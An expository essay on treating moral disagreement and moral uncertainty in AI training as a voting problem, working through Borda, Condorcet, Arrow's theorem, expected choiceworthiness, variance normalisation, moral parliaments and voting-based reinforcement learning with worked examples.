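# Voting as a way to combine moral preferences in AI training

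## Background: moral disagreement, voters and voting rules

Training an AI system usually requires a single objective, meaning one measure of better behaviour. But people disagree about what is right, and ethical theories conflict too. One response is to hold a vote and train the system on the result. The votes can come from ethical theories, individual people, annotators (people who compare a model's answers, usually for pay) or written principles. Anything whose moral verdicts are meant to influence the system is a *value source*, and a value source that casts a vote over some options is a *voter*. The mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual rankings or judgments into collective ones, which began in earnest in eighteenth-century France with Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet.

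Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, consider a content moderation system that must decide what to do with a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The photograph shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive. It is also an important historical document, which they treat as public domain. A norm against sexualised images of children counts towards removing the post, and the photograph's historical value counts towards leaving it alone. The system cannot abstain, because doing nothing leaves the photograph up. Baum and Slavkovik consider these two options, but a platform could also hide the photograph behind a warning screen, which gives three options: leave the post as it is (A), add a warning (B), or remove it (C).

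### Uncertainty and disagreement

A designer can be stuck on this question because nobody knows which moral view is right, or because the people whose views matter disagree. These two problems often occur together and are easy to confuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reserves the term *moral uncertainty* for uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. Someone could know every fact about the post, including whether many children will see it, and still not know whether a living person's dignity outweighs the historical record. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* examines the view that we should treat the two kinds of uncertainty more or less alike, which means having degrees of belief in moral theories just as a forecaster has a degree of belief in rain. Such a degree of belief,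 called a *credence*, is a number between 0 and 1, and the credences in all the theories under consideration add up to 1. The encyclopedia's example is a person who could kill one innocent person to save five, and has credence 0.5 in classical utilitarianism and 0.5 in a theory that absolutely forbids killing innocent people.

One person can be morally uncertain alone. Disagreement takes at least two people, and neither has to be uncertain. For example, one user may be sure the photograph must stay while another is sure it must go. Baum and Slavkovik define moral uncertainty as a lack of "agreement or clear guidance" about principles, which conflates the two. The difference matters when assigning votes. Credence measures how plausible a view is, while a headcount measures how many people hold it, and a view that one person in twenty holds might still deserve a credence of 0.5. Disagreement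 can be a reason for uncertainty, since learning that thoughtful people reject your view should probably make you less sure of it. But somebody has to make that inference, and the resulting credence need not match the share of people who hold the view.

Disagreement of this kind appears even in small groups reading the same text. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday moral dilemmas. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.92 on what would benefit the person in the story, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable, where two annotators typically gave the same answer about two times in three. The researchers settled the disagreements by majority vote, which is a sensible way to finish a dataset and also makes each disputed label the result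 of an election with three voters.

### Three kinds of aggregation, four kinds of voter

Baum and Slavkovik separate three jobs that all go by the name of aggregation.

*Value aggregation* combines the morally relevant features of an option into one evaluation, from a single point of view. Even one person has to choose how to combine them, and that choice can change the result. In one version of the photograph case, Baum and Slavkovik give removing the post one favourable mark (it protects children) and one unfavourable mark (it suppresses a historical document). They give leaving it up two favourable marks and one unfavourable mark. If only favourable marks count, leaving it up wins two to one. If only the most decisive feature of each option counts, both options can come out negative and tie. If any unfavourable mark is a veto, neither option is permissible.

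*Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across the possible situations and the moral views that might be correct. Baum and Slavkovik define it as an expected value:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here a is an option, c is a possible context, v is a moral view, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that c is the right context and v the right view. For each option, one multiplies the value that each view assigns to it by Pr(c, v) and adds up the results. Philosophers call the value that an ethical theory assigns to an option the option's *choiceworthiness*.

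Suppose the context is known, and the designer has credence 0.6 in a theory that scores leaving the photograph up at 10 and removing it at 0. The remaining 0.4 goes to a theory that scores leaving it up at 0 and removing it at 20. Leaving it up then has an expected value of 6, and removing it has 8. If every number in the first theory is doubled, its ranking stays the same, but leaving the photograph up now has the higher expected value, at 12. The formula therefore works only if both theories' scores are in the same unit, and it is far from clear that they are. In the killing case above, someone would have to say whether four extra deaths are worse for a utilitarian than one forbidden killing is for the rival theory. Voting is attractive here because a ballot can be a ranking, which needs no unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to the analogy between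 social choice and theories that only rank options.

*Social aggregation* combines the judgments or preferences of different people. Formally, a function takes each person's ranking of the options and returns one or more winners.

The four kinds of voter in AI training fit into this scheme, though not one to a box:

- **Ethical theories.** Someone works out how each theory ranks the options and counts that ranking as a ballot, with credence as the number of votes. The problem is one of uncertainty aggregation, but the procedure comes from social aggregation.
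- **Models of individual people.** A program learns from a person's past choices how that person would rank new options, and the predicted ranking votes in the person's place. This is social aggregation, but each ballot already contains some value aggregation, because the model has to weigh features of the case as that person would.
- **Annotators.** Their comparisons go into a single scoring function, which is social aggregation whether or not anyone intended a vote. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions, the error measures that training minimises, as implicit aggregation rules.
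- **Members of the public who judge principles.** They vote on general statements, and developers then train the model to follow the winners. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that such a list of principles is itself a product of preference aggregation, and that somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

The photograph illustrates that last difficulty. Large majorities could vote for both "protect the dignity of children" and "preserve the historical record", and the moderation system would be no closer to a decision, because it would still have to aggregate the two values after the vote. Baum and Slavkovik argue more broadly that social aggregation relocates moral choices instead of avoiding them.

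### From comparisons to a trained model

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a trained system chooses its actions or answers. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Nobody can write a formula for the reward for most moral questions, so developers learn it from people, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*.

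It starts with *pairwise comparisons*: an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a function r that gives every answer a score, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 0.4 predicts a 60/40 split. Finally, developers train the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

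If that penalty is weak, a modest majority among the annotators can make the model's answers nearly uniform. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and annotators prefer one of them 60 to 40. The trained model gives the preferred answer 60% of the time with β = 1 and about 88% of the time with β = 5.

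The 60/40 split could mean that there is a right answer and 40% of the judgments missed it. In that case, annotators are interchangeable, and pooling their comparisons cancels the noise. The split could also mean that 40% of the annotators hold a different view and were outvoted. The comparisons alone do not settle which reading is correct. Halpern and colleagues argue that under the second reading, fitting the reward model is a way of choosing between people as well as statistical estimation. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers as the Borda count does.

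### Voting rules on one profile

A *voting rule* is a procedure that turns many rankings or scores into one collective choice. A complete list of the voters' rankings is a *profile*. Suppose the votes on the photograph split like this:

- 60% rank A over B over C: leave the post alone, or else add a warning, and remove it only as a last resort.
- 40% rank B over C over A: add a warning, or else remove the post, but do not leave it as it is.

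The percentages could be shares of annotators or credences in two ethical theories. The arithmetic is the same.

Under *plurality*, each voter names a favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Here A wins with 60%. In a *majority comparison* between two options, the one that more voters prefer wins. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that wins its majority comparison against every other option, as A does here. The *Copeland* rule ranks options by how many majority comparisons they win.

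The *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it and adds the points over all voters. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 points per voter, and B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

| Option | First places | Majority comparisons won (Copeland) | Borda points per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
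| A: leave as it is | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| B: add a warning | 40% | 1 | 1.4 |
| C: remove | 0% | 0 | 0.4 |

So B wins under Borda, although a clear majority prefers A to B. An option's Borda score is also the sum of its vote shares in the majority comparisons. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, for a total of 1.4, while A gets 0.6 against each of the others, for a total of 1.2. B's unanimous win over C, which nobody ranks first, makes up for its defeat by A. If a share p of the voters has the first ranking and everyone else has the second, A scores 2p and B scores 2 − p, so A needs more than two thirds of the voters to win.

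Whether that is a defect is open to argument. Most voters prefer A to every other option, but 40% put A last and no voter puts B last. If the minority thinks that leaving the picture up is a serious wrong, and the majority finds a warning screen mildly annoying, B looks like the better choice. But rankings don't record how strongly voters feel. Borda in effect uses the number of options a voter ranks between A and B as a stand-in for strength of feeling, and that number depends on which options are on the ballot.

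Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about which voting rule is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists ongoing disputes between defenders of the Condorcet winner and defenders of the Borda winner. It opens with an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates, and three rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. One candidate has the most first places, eight, but the other 13 voters rank that candidate last. Another, the Condorcet winner, beats every rival one on one, in the closest case by 11 votes to 10. A third has the highest Borda score, with 44 points against the Condorcet winner's 38.

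### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

With only two options, most of these difficulties disappear. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when a voter switches sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that unequal voting weights violate the requirement to treat voters alike. That would be an objection if the voters were citizens, but when the voters are ethical theories, the weights are meant to differ because the theories have different credences.

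With three options, majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups:

- one third ranks A over B over C;
- one third ranks B over C over A;
- one third ranks C over A over B.

Two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland gives each option one win and Borda gives each an average of one point per voter, so both end in a three-way tie. Voting in rounds produces a winner that depends on the order. C wins if A meets B first, because A beats B and then loses to C, while A wins if B meets C first. A reward model cannot reproduce these majorities, since it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

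The three options for the photograph have a natural order, from least to most restrictive, and the cycle requires a group of voters who rank the middle option last. Some people might do so because they feel that a warning screen brands the picture as obscene and then shows it anyway. But Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparison always produces a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd and each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they lie from it. Many moral questions have more than one dimension, however, and then voters' preferences may not follow this pattern.

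Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that cycles are one symptom of a general problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, Arrow asked for a procedure that accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle. It should also meet three conditions:

- **Pareto:** if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
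- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they place anything else.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else prefers.

*Arrow's theorem* states that with at least two voters and three or more options, no procedure does all of this.

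Majority comparison satisfies the three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. In the 60/40 profile, if the minority changes its mind only about C, its ranking could become B over A over C. Every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but A's score rises from 1.2 to 1.6 while B's stays at 1.4, so A overtakes B. The collective decision on whether to add a warning therefore changes because some voters changed their minds about removal.

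Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments, and a designer can reject one. Independence is the usual candidate. The case for it is weaker than its name suggests, because it treats other options as irrelevant to the ranking of a pair even when they are on the ballot. It is also unclear how far the theorem applies when the voters are moral considerations. In the 1980s Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so there is no reason to require a procedure that can handle every ranking it might have had. That seems right, and it would also apply to an ethical theory with fixed content. But it does not fully avoid the problem, because related impossibility theorems hold for a single fixed profile of rankings. Instead of independence, they require the procedure to treat any two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of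 votes on them is the same.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. If voters grade each option, say from "excellent" to "terrible", and the option with the highest median grade wins, the procedure can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions. But voters must mean roughly the same thing by the grades, and if their standards differ too much, a similar impossibility result applies. Amartya Sen similarly found that numerical utilities help only if one person's units are comparable with another's. Ethical theories lack such a common unit, which is what made rankings attractive in the first place.

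## Ethical theories as voters

The main rival to a vote among ethical theories is an average of their scores, and philosophers turned to voting largely because of what goes wrong with the average. In *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord call the averaging rule *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. It is Baum and Slavkovik's expected value for the case where nobody doubts the facts:

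EC(a) = Σ C(T) · CW_T(a)

Here C(T) is the credence in theory T, and CW_T(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to T. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

The argument for the rule is that people already handle doubts about facts this way, and it would be odd to handle moral doubts differently. Suppose Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to work out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

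### When theories share no unit

Another character in the book, Susan, has to decide how to use a medicine. Her credence is 0.5 that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal and 0.5 that it doesn't matter at all. Option A is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. Suppose "extremely wrong" scores −100 and "slightly wrong" scores −5:

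| Option | Chimpanzees don't matter | Chimpanzees matter | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected choiceworthiness with the "matter" column × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | −50 | −50,000 |
| B | −5 | −5 | −5 | −2,502.5 |
| C | −100 | 0 | −50 | −50 |

B wins because A and C each carry an even chance of something terrible, while Susan is certain that B is only slightly wrong. That looks like the right answer, but if we multiply every number in the second theory by 1,000, C wins easily. As with the photograph, rescaling changes the winner without changing the theory's ranking, and neither theory determines the right scale.

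Even closely related theories can have this problem. Utilitarians count a benefit equally whoever receives it, while prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, for example by taking the square root of each person's lifetime welfare. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more good years. For a person who has lived 16 years, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. For a person who has lived 64 years, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. So one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord believe that some theories share a unit. They keep the expected value formula for those and propose voting methods for the rest.

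### Fanaticism

Even with a common unit, a theory with tiny credence can dominate the decision because the stakes are so high according to that theory. This problem is called *fanaticism*. Suppose Doug can tell a lie that mildly harms one person and saves ten lives. He has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and not lying scores 0, and credence 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If an absolute prohibition means a score of minus infinity, then the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, and it would be the same if Doug's credence in absolutism were one in a billion. At his actual credences, a finite score of −1,000 is also enough to outweigh the ten lives.

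Giving absolutism a credence of exactly zero would require Doug to be certain that no argument or evidence could ever change his mind, which seems overconfident about a view that some readers attribute to Kant. He could instead accept the result, but he should then also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and the formula gives no answer when infinities appear on both sides. The main reply in *Moral Uncertainty* is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since someone might give a small credence to an infinitely good heaven. That is true, but it means the rule fails for both kinds of uncertainty.

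*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024) gave the first mathematical definition of fanaticism, as a property of the functions that combine many theories' scores into one ranking. It also proposed two rules without that property. One chooses the option with the highest trimmed mean, an average taken after discarding the most extreme scores. The other chooses the option with the highest median. In Doug's case, the median follows utilitarianism, which holds nearly all the credence, so he lies and saves the ten. But a median can also ignore stakes that deserve attention. If theories with a combined credence of 0.51 gave an option the same mildly favourable score, the median would stay at that score even if a theory with the remaining 0.49 rated the option catastrophic. Both rules also still need a common scale, because they sort scores from different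 theories into one order.

### MacAskill's argument for the Borda count

MacAskill published the argument for treating moral uncertainty as a voting problem in 2016, and *Moral Uncertainty* develops it. The argument begins with the premise that some plausible theories only rank options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which difference is larger. Anyone with some credence in such a theory therefore has no number from it to put into the formula.

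With rankings but no common unit, the choice can depend only on how each theory ranks the options and how much credence it has. The second premise is that this is the same problem as an election with votes weighted by credence. It is easier than an ordinary election in one respect, because ethical theories cannot misreport their rankings. The Borda count has a poor reputation because voters in ordinary elections can gain by misreporting theirs.

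The third premise is that a good rule should use the whole of each ranking. Julia is a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot if she acquits him, and several people will die. She can convict him (A), call for a retrial (B), which makes a riot much less likely, or acquit him (C). The book gives her three theories with nearly equal credences. Slightly rounder numbers make the arithmetic easier:

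- credence 0.40 in a form of utilitarianism, which ranks A over B over C;
- credence 0.35 in a form of common-sense morality, which ranks B over C over A;
- credence 0.25 in a theory of strict duties, which ranks C over B over A.

The simplest rule, known as *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. It tells Julia to convict an innocent man, although theories with a combined credence of 0.60 rank that option last. *My Favourite Option*, which picks the option most likely to be the best one, gives the same answer. In the credence-weighted Borda count, Julia multiplies each theory's Borda points by its credence:

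- A: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35
- C: 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

So she calls for a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. The result doesn't depend on exact credences. If the other two theories keep their relative weights, A wins only when the credence in the utilitarian theory is above about 0.61.

But B is also the Condorcet winner here, so the case doesn't show that Borda is better than rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. The fourth premise is meant to show that. It is a condition that *Moral Uncertainty* calls Updating Consistency, which requires that raising your credence in a theory never make the outcome worse according to that theory. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner breaks the equivalent condition for voters. The book's example is a military commander who divides her credence among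 five theories and has four options. Under one such rule, option D wins at first. When she hears good arguments for a theory that ranks D above B and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 5/20, the winner changes from D to B.

The common voting rules that pass this test give points for each place in the ranking. Many points systems pass it, and a final premise, Cancellation, selects one of them. Cancellation holds that if your credence is split evenly on which option is better in every pair, then all the options are equally good choices. H. P. Young showed in 1974 that Borda is the only points system that satisfies it. Cancellation is probably the easiest premise to doubt. If half your credence goes to A over B over C and the other half to C over B over A, then B looks like a safe compromise, but Cancellation requires a three-way tie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that preferring B amounts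 to risk aversion, which their default theory doesn't include. The tie is at least defensible, since B might be nearly as good as each theory's favourite or nearly as bad as its last choice, and the rankings don't show which.

### Counting theories and counting options

My Favourite Theory's answer also depends on how finely we divide theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with credence 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible versions, each gets 0.09 and egoism becomes the favourite. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if you are certain that they will never disagree about what to do. But small differences between theories are so common that almost nobody's favourite theory would then have more than a very small credence. Borda avoids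 this problem because ten versions with the same ranking contribute exactly as much as one theory with their combined credence.

The winner under Borda voting depends on how we divide the options. In the book's example, a runaway train will kill five people. You can do nothing (A), flick a switch so that it kills one person instead (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). You have credence 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks B over C over A, 0.3 in a simple Kantian theory that puts A first and ties the other two, and 0.3 in a more refined Kantian theory that ranks A over B over C. Because of the tie, the book uses a version of the Borda score that subtracts the number of better options from the number of worse ones. B wins with 0.5 against 0.4 for A. But if you can flick the switch left or right with the same effect, and we count those as two options, A wins with 0.6 against 0.5 for each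 way of flicking the switch.

The reply is to give every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. Flicking left and flicking right then split the size of the original option, each option's points depend on the total size of the options ranked above and below it, and B wins again. This works when everyone agrees that two options are really one. It helps less when they disagree, because somebody has to decide how large each option is, and the ethical theories don't include sizes.

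Removing a losing option can also change the winner, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. In the book's hiring example, three theories with credences 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 rank the candidates A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. C wins under Borda. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Comparing each option with every conceivable option, instead of just the available ones, would prevent this. But nobody could do that calculation, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively accept the inconsistency.

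Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises a deeper doubt about whether a vote can handle theories that only rank options. Borda seems to turn rankings into numbers implicitly, because it treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, although the theory contains no such information. The book treats Borda scores as a device for reaching a decision, not as a measure of choiceworthiness. This answers the objection that Borda misdescribes the theories, but the equal steps still determine which option wins. Other points systems also satisfy Updating Consistency, so the case for equal steps rests heavily on Cancellation.

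### Equal say for theories with scores

Some theories do have meaningful gaps between options but still lack a common unit. For these, a Borda count throws away too much. Suppose two theories, each with credence 0.5, score options A, B and C as follows:

- first theory: 10, 9 and 0;
- second theory: 0, 90 and 100.

B is an obvious compromise because it scores close to the top option under each theory, but Borda gives a three-way tie. Averaging the raw numbers gives C, but only because the second theory happens to use larger numbers.

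*Variance normalisation* divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. The standard deviations are about 4.5 and 45, so the first theory's scores become 2.2, 2.0 and 0, and the second's become 0, 2.0 and 2.2. B now wins with an average of 2.0, against 1.1 for each of the others.

Ted Lockhart's method, which sets every theory's best option to 10 and its worst to 0, would also choose B. But it gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into "very good" and "very bad". Suppose one theory scores five of ten options at 0 and five at 1, while another scores one at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. Lockhart's method gives both theories the same range, so the first puts the maximum difference between far more pairs of options. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, so variance normalisation makes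 the second theory's range more than twice the first's.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argued that this is the right way to give equally credible theories equal influence, and *Moral Uncertainty* sets out two versions of the argument. The first is geometrical and represents a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equal influence requires equal standard deviations.

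The second version adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one more vote will change an election. Suppose we don't yet know how credence will be divided among the theories. A small increase in credence in any theory should then improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation achieves this when the same scaling is used both to make the decision and to measure the improvement. The agreement between the two definitions is striking, though both assume that theories should have an equal say.

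Andrew Sepielli objected that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. If a decision is less important according to one theory, that theory should have less influence on it. Defenders reply that without a common unit there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, so any other scaling would favour one theory without a reason. Still, if we rescale the scores for each decision, a theory on which the matter is trivial has as much influence as one on which it is grave. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to ease this tension by giving each theory the same total number of points, which can be concentrated on one option or spread evenly, as in cumulative voting. However, the result depends on where a theory's zero lies. Scores of 8 and 5 divide the points roughly 62 to 38, while scores of 108 and 105 divide them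 almost evenly, although the gap between the options is the same.

### The moral parliament

In all these rules, the ballots are fixed before the count begins. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that we could instead imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and those delegates negotiate before they vote. In Newberry and Ord's more detailed version, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. The delegates believe the winner will be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would stop believing in the lottery after the first vote, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know.

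In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has credence 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 0.1 that the welfare of all animals matters, and 0.2 in a theory that forbids pork. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, with a combined credence of 0.5. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it. This is plausible, but they reached it by imagining how the talks would go, and someone else could imagine them differently.

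*Metanormative Methods*, a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates voting from bargaining. In voting, a single body representing all the theories makes one decision. In bargaining, each theory has a share of a budget and its representatives can make deals, so the outcome is the sum of what the representatives separately choose to do. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the representatives bargain first and then vote.

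Bargaining can take account of strength of preference without a common unit. Suppose two theories have credence 0.5 each. Option A scores 10 on the first and 1 on the second, B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 6 on both. If neither side compromises, they face a lottery between A and B with an expected value of 5.5 for each, so both sets of delegates prefer the compromise. If the first theory's numbers are doubled, its delegates still prefer the compromise, which is now worth 12 to them, while the lottery is worth 11. The expected choiceworthiness rule picks the compromise with the original numbers but switches to A after the doubling. Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments could choose a compromise that this rule would never pick, such as one worth 5 to each side. That would need a different procedure or cautious delegates, because delegates who maximise expected value would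 prefer the lottery.

Trading votes across decisions matters even more. For example, three equally credible theories might be used to judge three separate proposals, each worth +1 on two theories and −10 on the third, with a different theory losing each time. Majority vote, which is equivalent to Borda when there are two options, approves each proposal by two to one. Together, the three proposals are worth 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 on every theory, which is worse than doing nothing. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson shows that problems of this kind affect My Favourite Theory, which he had once defended, as well as My Favourite Option, Borda and variance normalisation.

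A parliament that considered the three proposals together would reject them. A parliament that met separately for each proposal could make the same mistake, though, and one that considered every decision in a lifetime at once would never finish. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this problem and recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament. They also admit that a full set of rules for it may be as hard to find as the ideal form of government.

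### Where the credences come from

None of these procedures determines how much credence each theory should get. *Moral Uncertainty* leaves open whether to use the credences a person actually has or those the evidence supports. That may be good enough for a person making a private decision, but the designer of an AI system has to enter specific numbers, and two applied studies took theirs from very different sources.

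Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, took their credences from the public, using the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They kept the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas and wrote six moral principles as simple tests. Three were forms of utilitarianism: save the most lives of any kind, save the most human lives, or save the most years of human life, assuming that everyone lives to 85. The other three were rules of duty, such as sparing pedestrians who are crossing legally. A respondent's credence in a principle was the share of their choices that fitted it, and these credences determined the make-up of a 100-member parliament.

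Kuilman and colleagues then compared Borda, majority vote and My Favourite Theory by counting how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda seemed to do better on average, but results varied so much between dilemmas that they declined to call it a significant improvement. The test was also narrow because each dilemma had only two options, so Borda differed from majority vote mainly in letting members give zero points when their principle didn't apply. The credences are doubtful too, since someone who saves three people instead of one fits all three utilitarian principles without necessarily believing any of them. Averaging these figures over the population also treats how common certain choices are as a measure of how plausible a theory is. Kuilman and colleagues acknowledge that they left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalise, and they warn of "garbage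 in, garbage out".

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, based their weights on a survey of philosophers instead. Support for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics was 32%, 31% and 37%, so they gave their three theories equal weight. They trained a separate language model for each theory on a public dataset of moral examples, divided each model's scores by their standard deviation and added the results. On a test of everyday moral judgments, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% for the utilitarian, deontological and virtue models alone.

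The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that the method handles moral uncertainty well. Combining imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy, whatever they classify. The test also rewarded agreement with common sense, which the researchers say can be wrong. In addition, the models were rough stand-ins for the theories. The people who wrote the "utilitarian" examples rated the well-being of one person in each story, not of everyone affected. The deontological model's score was its estimated probability that an action was permissible, not a measure of how wrong the action would be.

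Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined model with Delphi, a system trained directly on ordinary moral judgments. Over 16 pairs of actions, the students agreed with the combined model 14 times and with Delphi 13 times. All three thought neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gave reasons for its answers.

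## Letting theories vote while an agent learns

In the experiment by Takeshita and colleagues, each moral judgment was independent of the others, and no model learned from the combined scores. Voting gets harder when an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes many small actions, each of which affects the choices it faces later. Casting a theory's vote on an action requires an estimate of what the action will lead to, which depends on how the other theories will vote in later steps.

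In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built the first working algorithms for this problem. They tested the two algorithms, Nash voting and variance voting, on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Each has a serious flaw that the other mostly avoids.

### A separate score for each theory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores everything the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman replace it with one choiceworthiness function per theory. Theory i's function, W_i(s, a, s′), scores taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. In their experiments, the utilitarian function subtracts a point for every person harmed. The deontological function counts only harm that the agent causes, and pushing someone counts for more than diverting a trolley.

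From these scores the agent learns a second function for each theory:

Q_i(s, a) = E[W_i(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ_i · W_i(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ_i² · W_i(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …], where s₀ = s and a₀ = a

This is the total choiceworthiness, according to theory i, that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its actual policy afterwards. That policy is a compromise among all the theories and may be quite different from what theory i recommends. The discount factor γ_i lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later results count for less. Each theory could have its own discount factor, but the experiments set them all to 1 because the episodes were short.

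Each theory also has a credence C_i, which the designer fixes in advance. If all the theories shared a unit, the designer could use the credence-weighted total as an ordinary reward. Without a shared unit, the total depends on how each theory's values are scaled. When Ecoffet and Lehman raised the deontological penalty for diverting a trolley from 1 to 10, the trained agents often behaved differently.

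They therefore adopt a principle of *proportional say*: a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. In their more exact version, every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget by the same rule for every theory. The algorithm then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budgets, so splitting a theory into variants that agree about the case at hand doesn't change the outcome. Scaling the budgets would let such a split decide the vote. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and the budgets are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, equal to our credence in each. Utilitarianism could then cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and deontology one of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If we split deontology into two agreeing variants with credence 0.2 each, they could cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89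 between them and win.

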